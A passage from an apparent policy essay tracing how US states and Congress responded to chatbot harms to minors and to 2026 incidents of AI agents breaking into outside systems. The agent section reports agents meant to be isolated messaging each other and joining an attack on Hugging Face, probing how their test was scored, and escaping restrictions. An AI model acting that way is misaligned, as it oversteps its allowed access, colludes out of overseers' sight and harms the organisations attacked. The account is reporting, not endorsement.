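New York acted first, passing a law on companion chatbots as part of its state budget in May 2025. The law took effect that November. According to the Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026), companies must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not talking to a human. Companies must also have a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thinking. Setzer's case had been public for about seven months when the budget passed, but the Raines had not yet sued.

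In California, Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and Garcia campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. It requires notices and a suicide-prevention procedure. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break every three hours, and the company must take steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images. Unlike the GUARD Act, SB 243 lets people who have been harmed sue. The bill was already well advanced in August, when the Raines came forward and Adam became the second victim associated with it. Under Kingdon's model, an event should help most when a proposal already exists.

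On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain kinds of harm. He worried, as Smith had, that it might end up banning children from using such tools at all.

SB 243 became a model for bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington. According to NPR, consumer advocates regard it as friendly to industry, and technology companies had a large part in drafting many of the later bills. Some that became law in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. It has been suggested that the companies' support for regulation made a law less likely in 2023. In the states, laws passed with the industry's help, though that help may have made them weaker.

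Neither of the 2025 laws would clearly have applied to Bing Chat, which did not remember earlier conversations. New York's law defines an AI companion partly by its ability to remember them, and California's by its ability to sustain a relationship over several conversations.

New York's second law comes much closer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, during her campaign for re-election, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists 12 kinds of behaviour that chatbots may not show to anyone under 18. According to AFP's *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026), a chatbot may not produce anything suggesting that it is human or alive, that it experiences human emotions, or that it has a personal relationship with the user. Sydney told Roose that it wanted to be alive and that it loved him, and an operator whose chatbot wrote those lines to a minor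 in New York would be breaking the law.

Hochul said she was protecting minors from chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", which describes Character.AI far better than a search engine, and there is no sign that she had Sydney in mind. The state's attorney general can seek damages or have a chatbot shut down. In the Associated Press article *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, questions where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The law also bans flattery without defining it, so a court may have to decide whether a chatbot can praise a child's essay.

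In September 2026, California adopted a law requiring developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they addressed those risks and submit to an independent audit. In October, eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

### AI agents that broke into other systems

Sydney wrote about hacking but could not do it. By 2026 companies were testing AI agents, which can run programs, use websites and carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack.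 METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

The victims were organisations, and nobody is known to have been physically hurt. OpenAI reacted about as fast as Microsoft had in 2023 and went much further. It paused some of its training for two weeks in August. After another agent got around its restrictions in September, the company halted the training and use of its most capable models with outside tools, except for some essential work.

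Officials responded on several fronts, but the break-ins did not cause everything that followed.

- **Inquiries.** Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September specifically because of Hugging Face. The FTC's investigation of the leading AI companies became public at the end of that month, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack.
- **State laws.** New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents, takes effect in January 2027. Hochul signed it in December 2025. A similar Californian law had been in force since the beginning of 2026.
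- **Voluntary accords.** On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody can enforce in court. The break-ins were part of the background, and so was a public call by Amodei for the industry to slow down.

Congress also became more active. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the next day that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. These proposals draw on ideas from before July, including the 2023 licensing framework, so the incidents probably made them more urgent but did not inspire them.

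Hawley's new proposal is more closely tied to the incidents. At a hearing on 30 September he called for a law that would make companies liable for damage done by agents they had recklessly designed. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that it would also make reckless users liable, so he now accepted part of an argument from Smith that he had earlier rejected. He said "No, no, no" to executives who asked for regulation while seeking an exemption from competition law and a part in writing the rules.

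By 1 December none of this had produced a binding federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of the House had formed a group to help Congress respond to AI incidents, and that Democrats would control both chambers from January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

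### The cases against the explanations

The deaths had the clearest effect on Congress. Hawley introduced a bill within six weeks of hearing from three parents. In 2023 he had questioned Smith sharply about Bing Chat but written no legislation specific to it. The users had also changed. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told the 2025 hearing that three in four teenagers had used AI companions. Bing Chat's testers in February 2023 were far fewer and mostly adults, so a bill in 2025 would have had more people to protect even if nobody had died.

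How quickly a company fixed its chatbot explains less about whether officials acted. OpenAI promised changes on the morning of the hearing, and the senators treated the promise as another reason to act. The Italian order suggests that officials don't need a victim to act, although it came from a regulator enforcing an existing law. It is also the only case here in which a government restricted a chatbot immediately.

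Congress remains the best explanation for the lack of a federal law. It has still not passed one, as far as is known, even though after the deaths it had almost everything that was missing in 2023. New York and California had the same evidence and passed laws within a year of Garcia's lawsuit. Legislatures in general were therefore not the obstacle, and a death alone was probably not enough to produce a law.

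| Case | Identifiable victim | Quick repair | Existing legal power | Ready bill | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | One person known to have been insulted by name | Yes, withdrawn within a day | None used | No | No law |
| Replika, 2023 | None named | Only after the order | Yes, EU data-protection law | Not needed | Immediate order, then a €5 million fine two years later |
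| Bing Chat, 2023 | Several people threatened, none known to have been injured | Yes, conversations capped within days | FTC powers, apparently not used against Microsoft | Partly, for children | A letter and Senate questions, but no law |
| Sewell Setzer, 2024 | Yes, a 14-year-old who died | No, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors 21 months later | Yes, lawsuits | Not at first | Settlement after 23 months, state laws after 15 and 20 months, GUARD Act pending |
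| Adam Raine, 2025 | Yes, a 16-year-old who died | Partly, OpenAI announced new protections soon after the lawsuit | Yes, lawsuits | Yes, in California | SB 243 signed after six months, GUARD Act pending, lawsuit pending in September 2026 |
| Agent break-ins, 2026 | Hugging Face and other organisations | Partly, OpenAI paused training but had further incidents | Yes, FTC powers and hacking laws, though untested for this | Partly, in drafts and older frameworks | Investigations and a voluntary accord within 11 weeks, but no federal law |
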